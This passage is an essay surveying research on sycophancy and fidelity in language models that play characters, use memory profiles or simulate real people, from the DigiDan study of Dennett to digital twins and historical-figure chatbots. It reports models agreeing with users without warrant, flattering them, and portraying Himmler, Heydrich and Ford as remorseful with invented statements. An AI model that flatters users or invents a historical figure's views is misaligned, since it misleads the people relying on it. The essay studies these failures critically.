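Shah and colleagues suggest a "grounding effect", in which the description gives the model a definite standpoint to answer from. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results for Llama 3.1 8B very well. Partial agreement scores 0.5, so an average of 0.05 means that Llama's characters rejected about nine in ten opinions outright. A monk, a therapist and a drug company executive would surely each find more to agree with among thousands of debatable remarks about diet, property and office life. Playing a character seems to have made this model more inclined to disagree in general. A simulated Kant that rejected nine in ten of a student's claims wouldn't flatter the student, but it might be no more faithful to Kant than one that accepted them all.

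The choice of characters probably contributed to the drop. Many of them are combative, and their average agreeableness was between 0.40 and 0.46 in ten of the 13 models, a little below the middle of the scale. This can't explain the whole drop, since the more agreeable half of the characters also fell short of the baseline.

Some of the kindest characters may also have disagreed with the user out of kindness to someone else. Sympathy raises a character's agreeableness score on the questionnaire, but a very sympathetic therapist has good reason to reject the claim that colleagues who mention their mental health are seeking attention.

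The scoring is crude, because a program looked for the four labels, or for keywords if it found no label, and the paper reports no results from a check against human readers. The model also had to open with a verdict, so it couldn't avoid disagreement as Peter Singer AI usually did, by calling an idea thoughtful and moving on. Agreement isn't always sycophantic, since the character may really hold the opinion. To tell the difference, the researchers could have put each opinion and its opposite to the same character, because nobody with a settled view would agree with both.

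Still, the result is evidence that the Assistant's traits do not carry over equally into every character. In most of these small models, the characters' verdicts clearly differed from the Assistant's. The program did not count compliments, so those could still have carried over.

### Descriptions that raise agreement

Other descriptions push agreement far above the baseline. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Google's Gemma-2-9B three obliging characters, one of whom agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. Each character answered people who were pressing it to agree, and an AI judge rated the replies. The three scored between 0.79 and 0.99 on the researchers' index of sycophancy, depending on the kind of pressure. The same model scored about 0.35 with a neutral prompt and about 0.05 with a prompt written to prevent sycophancy. So the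 effect of playing a character on agreement depends a lot on the description.

Many builders ask for warmth, as Ghose did when he told Peter Singer AI to be friendly. Few would ask for sycophancy, but a model may treat a request for warmth as a request for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write grading criteria for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position".

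The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the criteria for 20 such qualities, one at a time, and on criteria for the opposite of each. In all 20 pairs, the model trained for the pleasant quality showed more unwarranted agreement, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. However, the researchers had picked these 20 because they expected this effect, and 20 qualities chosen at random shifted agreement in both directions. Training a model on a quality is also a much stronger intervention than naming that quality in a system prompt. The experiment mainly shows that training a model to be supportive can easily train it to agree with the user too.

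### Stronger models

None of the 13 models in the agreeableness study is close to the frontier. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, hardly changed when it took on a character. Shah and colleagues wonder whether larger models resist the influence of an agreeable personality, but they tested only one model of that size and found no clear trend across the rest.

Research on newer models has mostly varied the assistant's style without giving it a different identity. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Under an ordinary prompt they were often sycophantic and rarely cold, and an instruction to prioritise accuracy lowered sycophancy in every one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) instead made a chatbot more sycophantic, which increased both agreement and flattery on all 30 tasks. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four "personas"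 of GPT-5.4-mini, but all four were assistants: one objective, two sycophantic to different degrees, and one with no special instructions.

A short instruction can therefore still change how readily a frontier model agrees. But the instruction in *FIGS* states what the model should prioritise, while a description of Kant or of someone's grandmother leaves the model to infer how often that person would object.

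### What the model knows about the user

The text that a model receives before a conversation often also describes the user. Many commercial assistants keep a memory profile, a summary of what earlier conversations revealed about the user, and supply it to the model later. Unlike a simulated Kant, a griefbot or a simulated future self needs such a profile because it is supposed to know the user.

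Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), from MIT and Penn State, studied the effect of real users' histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday quarrels, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the storyteller was in the wrong. Each account ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint at any fault.

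With no background information, the models cleared the storyteller of all blame in 30% to 73% of replies. Adding a student's memory profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% to about 75%), 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations behind those profiles raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. In Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points, but the profiles made no significant difference. Neither significantly changed the rate in GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models.

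It seems odd that a profile summarising a student's conversations should have more influence than the conversations themselves. The researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Two details support this suspicion. They had rewritten the quarrels so that any student could plausibly have been involved, so the profiles had little to add. And in the two models they checked, a more accurate picture of a student's personality did not significantly change how often the model agreed.

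Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the facts in a user's profile affect a model's agreeableness, or whether having any profile is enough. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. They gave the messages to fourteen models with no profile, with that user's profile or with someone else's. They counted only agreement with claims the model should have corrected or questioned, and their automatic grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

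The right profile, placed just before the message, raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while the wrong one made little difference. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

A profile can increase agreement without any instruction to personalise, provided it fits what the user is saying. Perhaps a fitting profile makes a doubtful claim look better founded. A model might be less likely to question a user's claim that their new restaurant can't fail if the profile mentions twenty years as a chef. A chatbot playing the user's future self would have a fitting profile by design. However, the invented users had tidy one-paragraph profiles, and what chatbots remember about real users is patchier.

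Jain, Park and colleagues also found that the more accurately a model guessed a student's politics, the closer its political explanations came to the student's views. They had two models explain policies on ten political subjects, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Each step on a five-step scale of accuracy added 0.12 to 0.20 points to a rating out of four. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself.

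### Does agreement grow with the conversation?

Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play implies that agreement should build over a conversation, depending on the user's tone. Some researchers suspect that length alone has an effect. Jain, Park and colleagues gave their models long, unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, with nothing in them about the student. Agreement rose by 5 to 15 points in three of the five models. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain takes this to mean that length may sometimes matter more than content.

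The largest of those increases came from Llama 4 Scout, which produced gibberish after 55% of the unrelated conversations, so the researchers had to exclude those cases. But unwarranted agreement fell by 1.45 points when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding questions before their test messages. Personal conversation without a profile raised unwarranted agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation belonged to a different user.

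Another user's profile, unlike another user's conversation, had almost no effect. Both contain facts about the wrong person, but the conversation also contains many turns of friendly, personal talk, and the manner of that exchange may carry over. Agreement also varied with the user's attitude. When a message showed that the user did not want to hear disagreement, the models gave unwarranted agreement 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to disagreement. These messages may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits a model that continues a conversation in the direction the user has set.

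A profile also loses influence as more text follows it. With the technical conversation in between, the right profile added 3.87 points instead of 6.97. A character's description usually sits in the same place, at the top of the conversation, so its influence might fade too. A chatbot playing a combative philosopher could then grow milder as the conversation goes on. This is only a guess, because the Meta experiment assigned no characters.

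### Adviser or debating partner?

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, argue that the effect of giving a model a user profile depends on the role the model is playing. They gave nine models different tasks and inferred the roles from the tasks instead of assigning them. They assumed that a model acts as an adviser when asked for advice and as a peer in a debate. For each task, an AI judge compared a reply written with a randomly chosen user profile to one written without a profile.

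The profiles made the replies warmer in every setting. When users asked for personal advice, the judge found the reply with a profile more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. Knowing something about the user apparently helped the models suggest a different way of looking at the problem. In debates, however, the reply with a profile was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs.

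In Northeastern Global News' *How can you avoid AI sycophancy?* (2026), Kelley compares the debates to talking with the model "more as a friend", and the article recommends keeping conversations professional. The experiment gives only weak support for that recommendation. People often ask friends for advice, and the models kept to their positions when giving advice. The debates also differed from the advice conversations in more than the model's role. The researchers had chosen the position being challenged in the debates, so the models may have been more open simply because they had no particular reason to defend it.

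Many conversations with a simulated philosopher, including Häyry's, are closer to a debate than to a request for advice. A simulated figure's opinions come from a prompt or a corpus, so they also resemble the positions assigned in this experiment.

Kelley and Riedl also staged ten-round debates between two copies of one model, Qwen 3 235B. The defender became more likely to abandon its position as the objections continued. Giving the defender the challenger's profile made no significant difference, but the defender gave in significantly more often when the challenger argued from personal experience. Some of these reversals may have been reasonable, because a good argument should change minds. But the experiences were invented, and the defender could not check them. A simulated Kant might likewise resist a textbook objection to his view of lying, then yield to a user who describes comforting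 a dying parent with a lie.

### One tendency or several?

When Kelley and Riedl gave their models moral quarrels from Reddit, the profiles made the replies more comforting but didn't change how much blame the user received. A model can therefore become more comforting without agreeing more, so sycophancy may not be a single tendency. If it isn't, a change that stops a simulated figure from agreeing with users might not reduce its compliments.

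People who rate chatbots notice different components of sycophancy. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. Their ratings of the two kinds differed far more in uncritical agreement ($d$ = 2.17) and obsequiousness ($d$ = 1.85) than in excitement ($d$ = 0.46). An enthusiastic manner is therefore a fairly poor sign that a chatbot will agree with everything.

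Jain, Yost and Abdullah looked for separate tendencies inside Gemma-2-9B. They put the model in 948 situations where someone pressed it to agree, and ran each with the warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding characters and with a neutral prompt. An AI judge that saw only the replies sorted them into five classes with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It identified the approval-seeking character 72% of the time, mainly by its flattery, but the conflict-avoiding one only 19% of the time. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity told all of them apart perfectly.

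The classifier could have achieved its perfect score by detecting traces of the characters' different system prompts. So the researchers dropped the characters and used the situations alone to produce each type of agreement. A classifier trained on the resulting activity was right 96.7% of the time, but the situations also differed in wording. A better test was to train a classifier on one set-up and test it on the other. After a correction for the general effect of having a persona, its accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three types. This suggests that the model represents something about the type of agreement beyond the exact words of the prompt, although the prompts and situations may have shared some vocabulary.

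The largest part of the change in the model's activity was also nearly the same for all three types, which differed only in smaller components. The researchers examined 96 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words, and found that 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the other two. None was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. This one model, at least, seems to have a general tendency to agree, expressed in several styles.

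*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a different kind of common source, a broader process by which models revise their positions. It treats sycophancy as the visible part of this process and uses research on human conformity to suggest what governs it. People accept views close to their own more easily than distant ones, defend positions they have already committed to, and resist a majority better when they have even one ally. If models are similar, a simulated Kant who states his view of lying before the student speaks should hold out longer than one who hears the student's opinion first.

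Jain, Park and colleagues lean towards seeing agreement in personal quarrels and political mirroring as separate tendencies. In their study, agreement often rose with any kind of context, while mirroring rose only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. But a single tendency could produce both results, because a model can't mirror views it hasn't detected.

The most suggestive finding for simulated figures is how Gemma behaved under the neutral prompt. Its internal activity was closest to the conflict-avoiding character's in about 85% of cases, but its text most often resembled the approval-seeking character's. The compliments may come from a tendency to avoid disagreement. If other models work the same way, banning words like "insightful" and "thoughtful" would produce a figure that gave fewer compliments but still raised no objections.

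## How well can a model reproduce a thinker's views?

A simulated philosopher that argues with a user may still give arguments the real philosopher would have rejected. Checking this requires comparing its answers with the philosopher's own. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and religion, took part in such a comparison in 2022. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned a model on his work and tested whether readers could tell its answers from his.

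### Dennett and DigiDan

The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, and called the result DigiDan. GPT-3 was a base model, so it had not been trained to act as an assistant. The prompt was only an interviewer's question followed by Dennett's name.

The researchers wrote ten questions on themes from across Dennett's work, such as what a self is and whether animals suffer. Dennett answered each in 40 to 122 words, and the researchers collected four answers to each from DigiDan. They rejected answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality. Readers saw the five answers in random order and guessed which was Dennett's. They also rated each from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). Ordinary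 participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, instead tried to pick out the answer of an "actual human philosopher".

| Readers | Number | Correct guesses | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of DigiDan's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Philosophy blog readers | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

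The ordinary participants did not do significantly better than random guessing, which would get 20% right. The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% right.

The figure of 51% makes DigiDan look better than it was, because it had four chances per question to produce a tempting answer. Suppose that an expert was $v$ times as likely to pick Dennett's answer as any one of DigiDan's. Then

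$$\frac{v}{v+4} = 0.51, \quad \text{so} \quad v \approx 4.2$$

The same expert, choosing between Dennett's answer and one of DigiDan's, would be right with probability $v/(v+1)$, or about 81% of the time. This calculation is rough because DigiDan's answers varied a lot in quality, but the experts' ratings also show a wide gap between the two.

On the other hand, two of the questions were too easy. They concerned the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan mostly used their surnames. The experts scored 80% and 76% on these two and averaged about 44% on the other eight.

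DigiDan was sometimes ruder than Dennett. In one answer on free will, it wrote that most people "have almost no appetite for risk, for adventure, for novelty". No expert thought Dennett had written this answer. A model that hasn't been trained as an assistant can misrepresent a philosopher by being too harsh.

### Why passing for someone proves little

On the free will question, 11 experts chose one of DigiDan's answers and 8 chose Dennett's. Dennett had replied that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them has free will, and joked that we would have to institutionalise a person who lost that ability. The popular DigiDan answer called the question complex and said that there are different types of freedom, one of which is not being physically constrained. Compatibilists, who think we can be free even if physical forces determine everything we do, often make this point. Dennett was a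 prominent compatibilist, but almost any other compatibilist could have written the answer, and it may have passed as his because it was too general for him to disagree with.

Readers who don't know the philosopher are even less likely to notice an error. One of DigiDan's answers described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts gave it 1.20 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett, the joint lowest score in the study. Ordinary participants gave it 3.59 for resemblance to a real philosopher, which was above their average for Dennett's own answers. The two groups were asked different questions, but a student who consults a simulated Dennett is in much the same position as the ordinary participants.

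The researchers stress that they did not run a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine over many exchanges. They assume Dennett experts would have identified DigiDan in such a test. Häyry could ask follow-up questions, and he found his interview with Peter Singer AI "almost authentic" except where the chatbot avoided confrontation.

The corpus repeats a philosopher's best-known positions many times but may contain no reply to a new objection. The philosopher has to decide whether to reject the objection, qualify the theory or give something up. That decision depends on which commitments matter most to them, which their books may not reveal. Ten questions on familiar themes, each answered in a paragraph, hardly test whether a model can reproduce such a decision.

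Style is also an unreliable guide to fidelity. The researchers looked for five-word strings that also occurred in the training texts. They found 124 different strings in DigiDan's 3,240 words and 18 in Dennett's 745, or about 3.8 and 2.4 per hundred words. DigiDan therefore used Dennett's habitual phrases somewhat more often than Dennett did. Yet in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) writes that DigiDan captured Dennett's content better than his style, because it lacked Dennett's wit.

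### Can a robot have beliefs?

The "mistake" in Schwitzgebel's title concerns another of the ten questions, which asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether humans differ in some important way from chess machines, to which we ascribe beliefs as "convenient fictions". Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on beliefs. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby".

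Only five of the 25 experts thought this answer was Dennett's. Eleven chose a DigiDan answer that attributed beliefs to some existing robots and mentioned Rodney Brooks's work at MIT. Another eight chose a DigiDan answer with an odd slip, a long argument that chess computers do not have better internal representations than people, though nobody had suggested that they do.

The experts' mistake was understandable. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett argued that to have beliefs is to behave in ways we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires and assuming rational action, a method he called the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to save it, so by this standard the program has beliefs. Schwitzgebel says that Dennett became much more sceptical about AI towards the end of his career and warned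 about "counterfeit people". DigiDan's answer matched Dennett's earlier writings, which made up much more of the corpus than the later ones.

Dennett's comment makes the change look smaller. In July 2022 he told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer. He still insisted that chess computers are "very limited" agents, and that the intentional stance attributes to them beliefs about the pieces and the rules. So the experts may have rejected his answer partly because it stated his view poorly. His answer was a short paragraph with a joke and a couple of claims, and anyone who uses such a paragraph to judge a simulation should allow for that.

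The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggests that, to the extent that Daniel Dennett changed his mind, he did so by thinking further, and that an AI would have to question itself to do the same. DigiDan could not do this, because nothing it wrote affected its later answers. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog proposed giving more weight to an author's recent work. Schwitzgebel thought this was possible, but warned that relying heavily on a small set of texts can produce strange or unstable results.

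Without an adjustment like this, fine-tuning a model on writing from a thinker's whole career mixes the periods together. In one answer, DigiDan described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, published in 2003, as coming out next year.

### Fidelity against novelty

Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, argues that any such replica must trade fidelity against novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote what the person had written, but most users want it to combine ideas and answer questions the person never addressed. As it moves further from the texts, its answers become random or generic, and it stops resembling any particular person.

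Sharma compares this to an app that recommends restaurants. A good app finds new places similar to the ones you like, because suggesting only places you already visit is useless and picking at random ignores your tastes. You could also adjust how far its suggestions depart from your usual choices. Someone who mostly eats Mexican and Indian food would get more Mexican and Indian restaurants on a cautious setting, while a bolder setting might suggest a Thai restaurant that people with similar tastes rate highly.

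Sharma uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the existing texts. If fidelity also covers what the person would have said, a new answer can be fully faithful. Similarly, an app that correctly predicts you will love the Thai restaurant models your tastes better than one that only repeats your habits. But nobody can check a new answer against the texts. You can ask a living philosopher, just as you can test the app's prediction by eating at the restaurant.

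Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely words, but it does not adjust novelty in Sharma's sense. At a low temperature, the model gives its most probable answer, which could be close to the philosopher's texts or just a common idea. Schwitzgebel and colleagues tried various settings for DigiDan and found none notably better than the default.

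### Can a chatbot understand the work better than its author?

A model that can go beyond what an author wrote might find implications that the author missed. Häyry wondered whether Peter Singer AI had done this when it favoured precaution about roundworms and, if so, whether "the man or the machine" knows better.

The idea that a philosopher's own work can be used to correct him is older than chatbots. In his reply, Singer quotes Karl Marx, who thought that if Hegel had compromised, his followers should use the core of his thought to correct what he said on the surface. Singer allows that Hegel's professorial salary from the Prussian state may have kept him from seeing how radical his own ideas were. Singer claims "one great advantage over Hegel, although it won't last: I am still alive." If the chatbot's answer differs from his, he can say that some of his past writings support it but that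 he was mistaken, and explain why. Others may reject his reasons and prefer the chatbot's answer. Singer thinks this makes changes in his views more visible, so he cannot stand in the way of his own philosophy.

Singer is the authority on what he now believes, but not on what his earlier arguments imply or whether they were right. A chatbot could be useful with both questions by pointing out an implication that readers can check against the texts. The roundworms are a weak example, since Häyry had brought up precaution himself, and the robot question is a better one. An admirer of the early Dennett could argue that DigiDan's answer follows from the intentional stance and that Dennett was wrong to retreat from it, if he did. But that case would rest on Dennett's arguments, and it would be very little stronger because a model had produced the answer.

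A dead thinker can no longer admit a mistake, and the builder of a simulated Hegel cannot take corrections from him as Ghose did from Singer. Scholars can still object that an answer contradicts a text or ignores a late change of mind. Where the texts don't address a question, scholars can only offer rival interpretations, as Hegel's own followers did. A chatbot's answer to such a question is also an interpretation, and giving it in the first person is misleading.

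Karpus and Strasser (2025) report in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* that Dennett consented to DigiDan on the condition that no third party would have access to it and that it would not outlive him. The team deleted it after he died in 2024. Dennett had called such replicas counterfeits, but Karpus and Strasser ask whether some could be extensions of the person. They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. If DigiDan had any such connection to Dennett, it was probably stronger to the Dennett of the 1980s than to the Dennett who answered the ten questions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues doubt that it had any philosophical opinions.

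### How newer models do

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and later models imitate individuals better. The larger tests mostly concern people who have published no philosophy. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models samples of a person's past messages and asked them which of four replies to something new was really that person's. The test covered Chinese microblog users, Telegram users and characters from eight old novels. GPT-3.5 averaged 47.5% correct, GPT-5 71.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

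The averages probably overstate how well the newer models do. On the microblogs, where the wrong options were real replies by other people, GPT-5 scored 46.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53.9%. Both scored about 90% on the novels, where language models had written the wrong options. A model could do well there by spotting machine-written text or by remembering the novel.

Writing a reply was harder for the models than choosing one. An automatic judge scored their replies against the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-5 had the highest average, 2.13. Across the tasks, models did best on vocabulary and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and on recalling details from the person's past.

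Du and colleagues say that models remain considerably below the human baseline, but their evidence is thin. Three annotators tried 50 of the microblog questions and averaged 64%, or 66% by majority vote. GPT-5 got 60% on the same questions, three fewer correct answers than the majority vote. The annotators also didn't know the microblog users, and a close friend might have done much better.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a larger and stricter test. They built digital twins of real Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. Then 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and their twins answered the same questions. The researchers scored accuracy as

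$$1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{twin's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores $1 - 1/6 \approx 0.83$.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
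| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving a digital twin over 500 of a person's answers raised its accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person, and was not significantly better than giving it 14 demographic facts. No twin could be perfect, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. In an earlier test, such twins scored 72%. This was 88% of the score people got when their answers were compared with their own earlier ones, which works out to about 82%.

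The correlation measures whether the twins' answers put people in the right order, and the extra information helped more here. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. With full information it might answer 3 and 5, which are still one point off but in the right order. The correlation was still weak, at about 0.2. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall.

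On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they did worse where one answer was more socially acceptable than another.

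This pull towards the model's defaults could matter a great deal for a simulated philosopher, because philosophers often become famous for views that most people reject. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with moderate political opinions. But a model has usually been trained on far more text by and about a famous philosopher than 500 survey answers. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), which simulated the votes of individual politicians, found that extra information can help steer a model when it imitates a public figure. The models still leaned to the centre-left, both in predicting votes and in keeping to a politician's position in counterfactual debates.

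It is hard to test a simulation of a dead philosopher by checking whether it predicts their last book, because the model was probably pre-trained on the book or discussions of it. Peng and colleagues found signs of a similar problem. Their twins strongly tended to stick with a preselected option in a classic published experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency.

### Does more description help?

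Builders often try to improve a simulated figure by writing a longer description of it. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary of research at Columbia University, warns that richer descriptions make simulated people more progressive, a bias it calls "blue-shift" after the colour of the Democratic Party. The experiment behind this warning used invented people, and a language model wrote the extra description.

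*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used census data to draw 1,000 combinations of age, sex and race for each American state. Six open models then expanded these profiles to three levels of detail. The first added measurable facts such as income, the second added tastes and political affiliation, and the third was a free-form portrait. This produced about a million personas, which the researchers used to simulate presidential elections and opinion surveys.

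The simulated vote moved to the left as the models wrote more of each persona's description. When Llama 3.1 70B was used with free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, although the real results were probably in the models' training data. The more detailed personas also preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

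*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model. GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in eight of nine states using the basic census sketches, but in five when "objective" facts were added. Even in the eight states it got right, its vote shares were far off. In California, 98.2% of the sketches voted Democratic, compared with 58.7% of real voters.

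In Peng and colleagues' study, adding information that came from the people themselves improved the correlation, so these results don't show that true information about a real person makes a simulation worse. The problem more likely comes from having a model write the description. Li and colleagues found that descriptions became more positive in tone and more subjective as the models added detail. A builder who asks a chatbot for a vivid character sketch of Kant may therefore get a more cheerful man than the one in Kant's letters, and then instruct the simulated Kant to behave like him.

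## What do simulations of historical figures get wrong?

Making Heinrich Himmler sound remorseful is a more serious mistake than making Kant sound more cheerful than he does in his letters. Himmler led the SS and organised much of the Holocaust, but in January 2023 an iPhone app's simulation of him expressed deep regret to users. "My actions went much further than I intended," the chatbot wrote in a conversation that appears in The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*.

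### Remorse that nobody recorded

The app Historical Figures used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate 20,000 people. Sidhant Chadda, an engineer at Amazon, built it as a side project and hoped that students would learn from it. In *AI bot that lets you chat with Jesus, Hitler*, Ingram reports for NBC News that the simulated Hitler said killing Jews was "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary". The simulated Reinhard Heydrich, another organiser of the Holocaust, called it a tragedy.

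Neither man is known to have thought so, and Himmler's record contradicts his chatbot. In October 1943, Himmler told SS generals in Posen that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. Zane Cooper, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who has taught history, told the Post that it was as if all these ghosts had "hired the same PR consultants".

Cooper had asked the app's Henry Ford about his antisemitism. In the Post's account, Ford replied that his reputation as an antisemite rested on "a few isolated incidents". This is false, because Ford's newspaper attacked Jews for years. In The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*, Ford called the newspaper's articles "wrong and offensive" and said he deeply regretted them. That answer is harder to judge because the real Ford did apologize publicly in 1927, but a lawyer,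 Louis Marshall, drafted the apology, and in 1938 Ford accepted a medal from Nazi Germany. An accurate simulation might well repeat the apology. A student would also need to know how little that apology meant, which a figure speaking in the first person can hardly explain.

Chadda told Ingram that when he detected a hateful reply, he omitted it. A filter like this makes figures look more remorseful even if it changes nothing they write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a figure's replies express regret, 50% are hateful and 30% are evasive. Without the hateful half, the share expressing regret becomes

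$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.5} = 0.4$$

The filter didn't always work, though. The simulated Pol Pot said that "genocide was a necessary step", and the simulated Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, defended slavery. Nobody counted how many figures apologised, and people are more likely to share a screenshot of a Nazi apologising than one of a Nazi saying something dull.

Chadda also argued that the Himmler chatbot's lies might be realistic, since real people aren't always honest. This is a fair point about denials of responsibility. Several Nazi leaders denied responsibility at Nuremberg, and Himmler might have done the same if he had not killed himself first. But it doesn't explain the Heydrich chatbot's regret, because the real Heydrich died in 1942, when he had no reason to feign regret.

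Two years later, an Anne Frank chatbot from SchoolAI, a Utah company that sells classroom software, caused a similar scandal. Wilkins, in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, reports that when Henrik Schönemann, a historian in Berlin, questioned the chatbot, it avoided naming those responsible for Frank's death. "Instead of focusing on blame," it suggested remembering how important it is to learn from the past.

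Wilkins grants that the real Anne Frank wrote that people are "really good at heart". But Frank also assigned blame in her diary. In October 1942 she wrote that no two peoples in the world were greater enemies than the Germans and the Jews.

SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) attributes the problem to the chatbot's instructions, which told it to be brief, stay in character and keep to the lesson's theme. When asked who killed her, the figure had said she died of illness in a concentration camp, then changed the subject to building a better future. After the complaints, SchoolAI added instructions to answer hard questions directly and give context, even if that meant breaking character. The revised figure names Bergen-Belsen, and a note in brackets names the Nazi regime.

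After SchoolAI corrected an omission, its simulated Anne Frank still says, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." She wrote the famous line about goodness in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest, and her diary ends on 1 August. The chatbot's statement is a consoling guess, because nobody knows whether she still believed this in Bergen-Belsen.

### Softening and flattery

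A chatbot that plays Himmler as repentant can please a user much as a compliment does, because the user gets a civilised answer to a hard question and doesn't have to argue with a Nazi. A softened portrayal of Ford similarly lets a student who admires his cars go on admiring him. People who compare answers in preference training may favour such replies for the same reason, but the reports on the app don't establish that preference training produced them.

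Softening is still a different fault from sycophancy, because it need not depend on the user's views. Suppose two people ask a simulated Ford about the antisemitic articles in his newspaper, and one is appalled by them while the other agrees with them. A softened Ford would apologise to both, while a sycophantic Ford would apologise to the first and defend the articles to the second. Cooper plainly disapproved of the views he asked about, so his conversation can't show which fault he had found.

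The difference matters when correcting a simulated figure, because an instruction not to flatter doesn't tell a model to restore opinions it has cleaned up. Builders may not want those opinions restored. Chadda wanted accurate answers but didn't want dead Nazis spreading hate, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

These findings all concern obsolete software or, in SchoolAI's case, a particular set of instructions. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether current models invent remorse. The nearest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who found in 2025 that digital twins did worse on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable.

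### Thees and thous

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the best recent test of historical voices, found that models made the past look stranger than it was. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, avoiding famous authors, whose books a model might have memorised. The model has to answer in the voice of a kind of person, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, rather than a celebrated individual.

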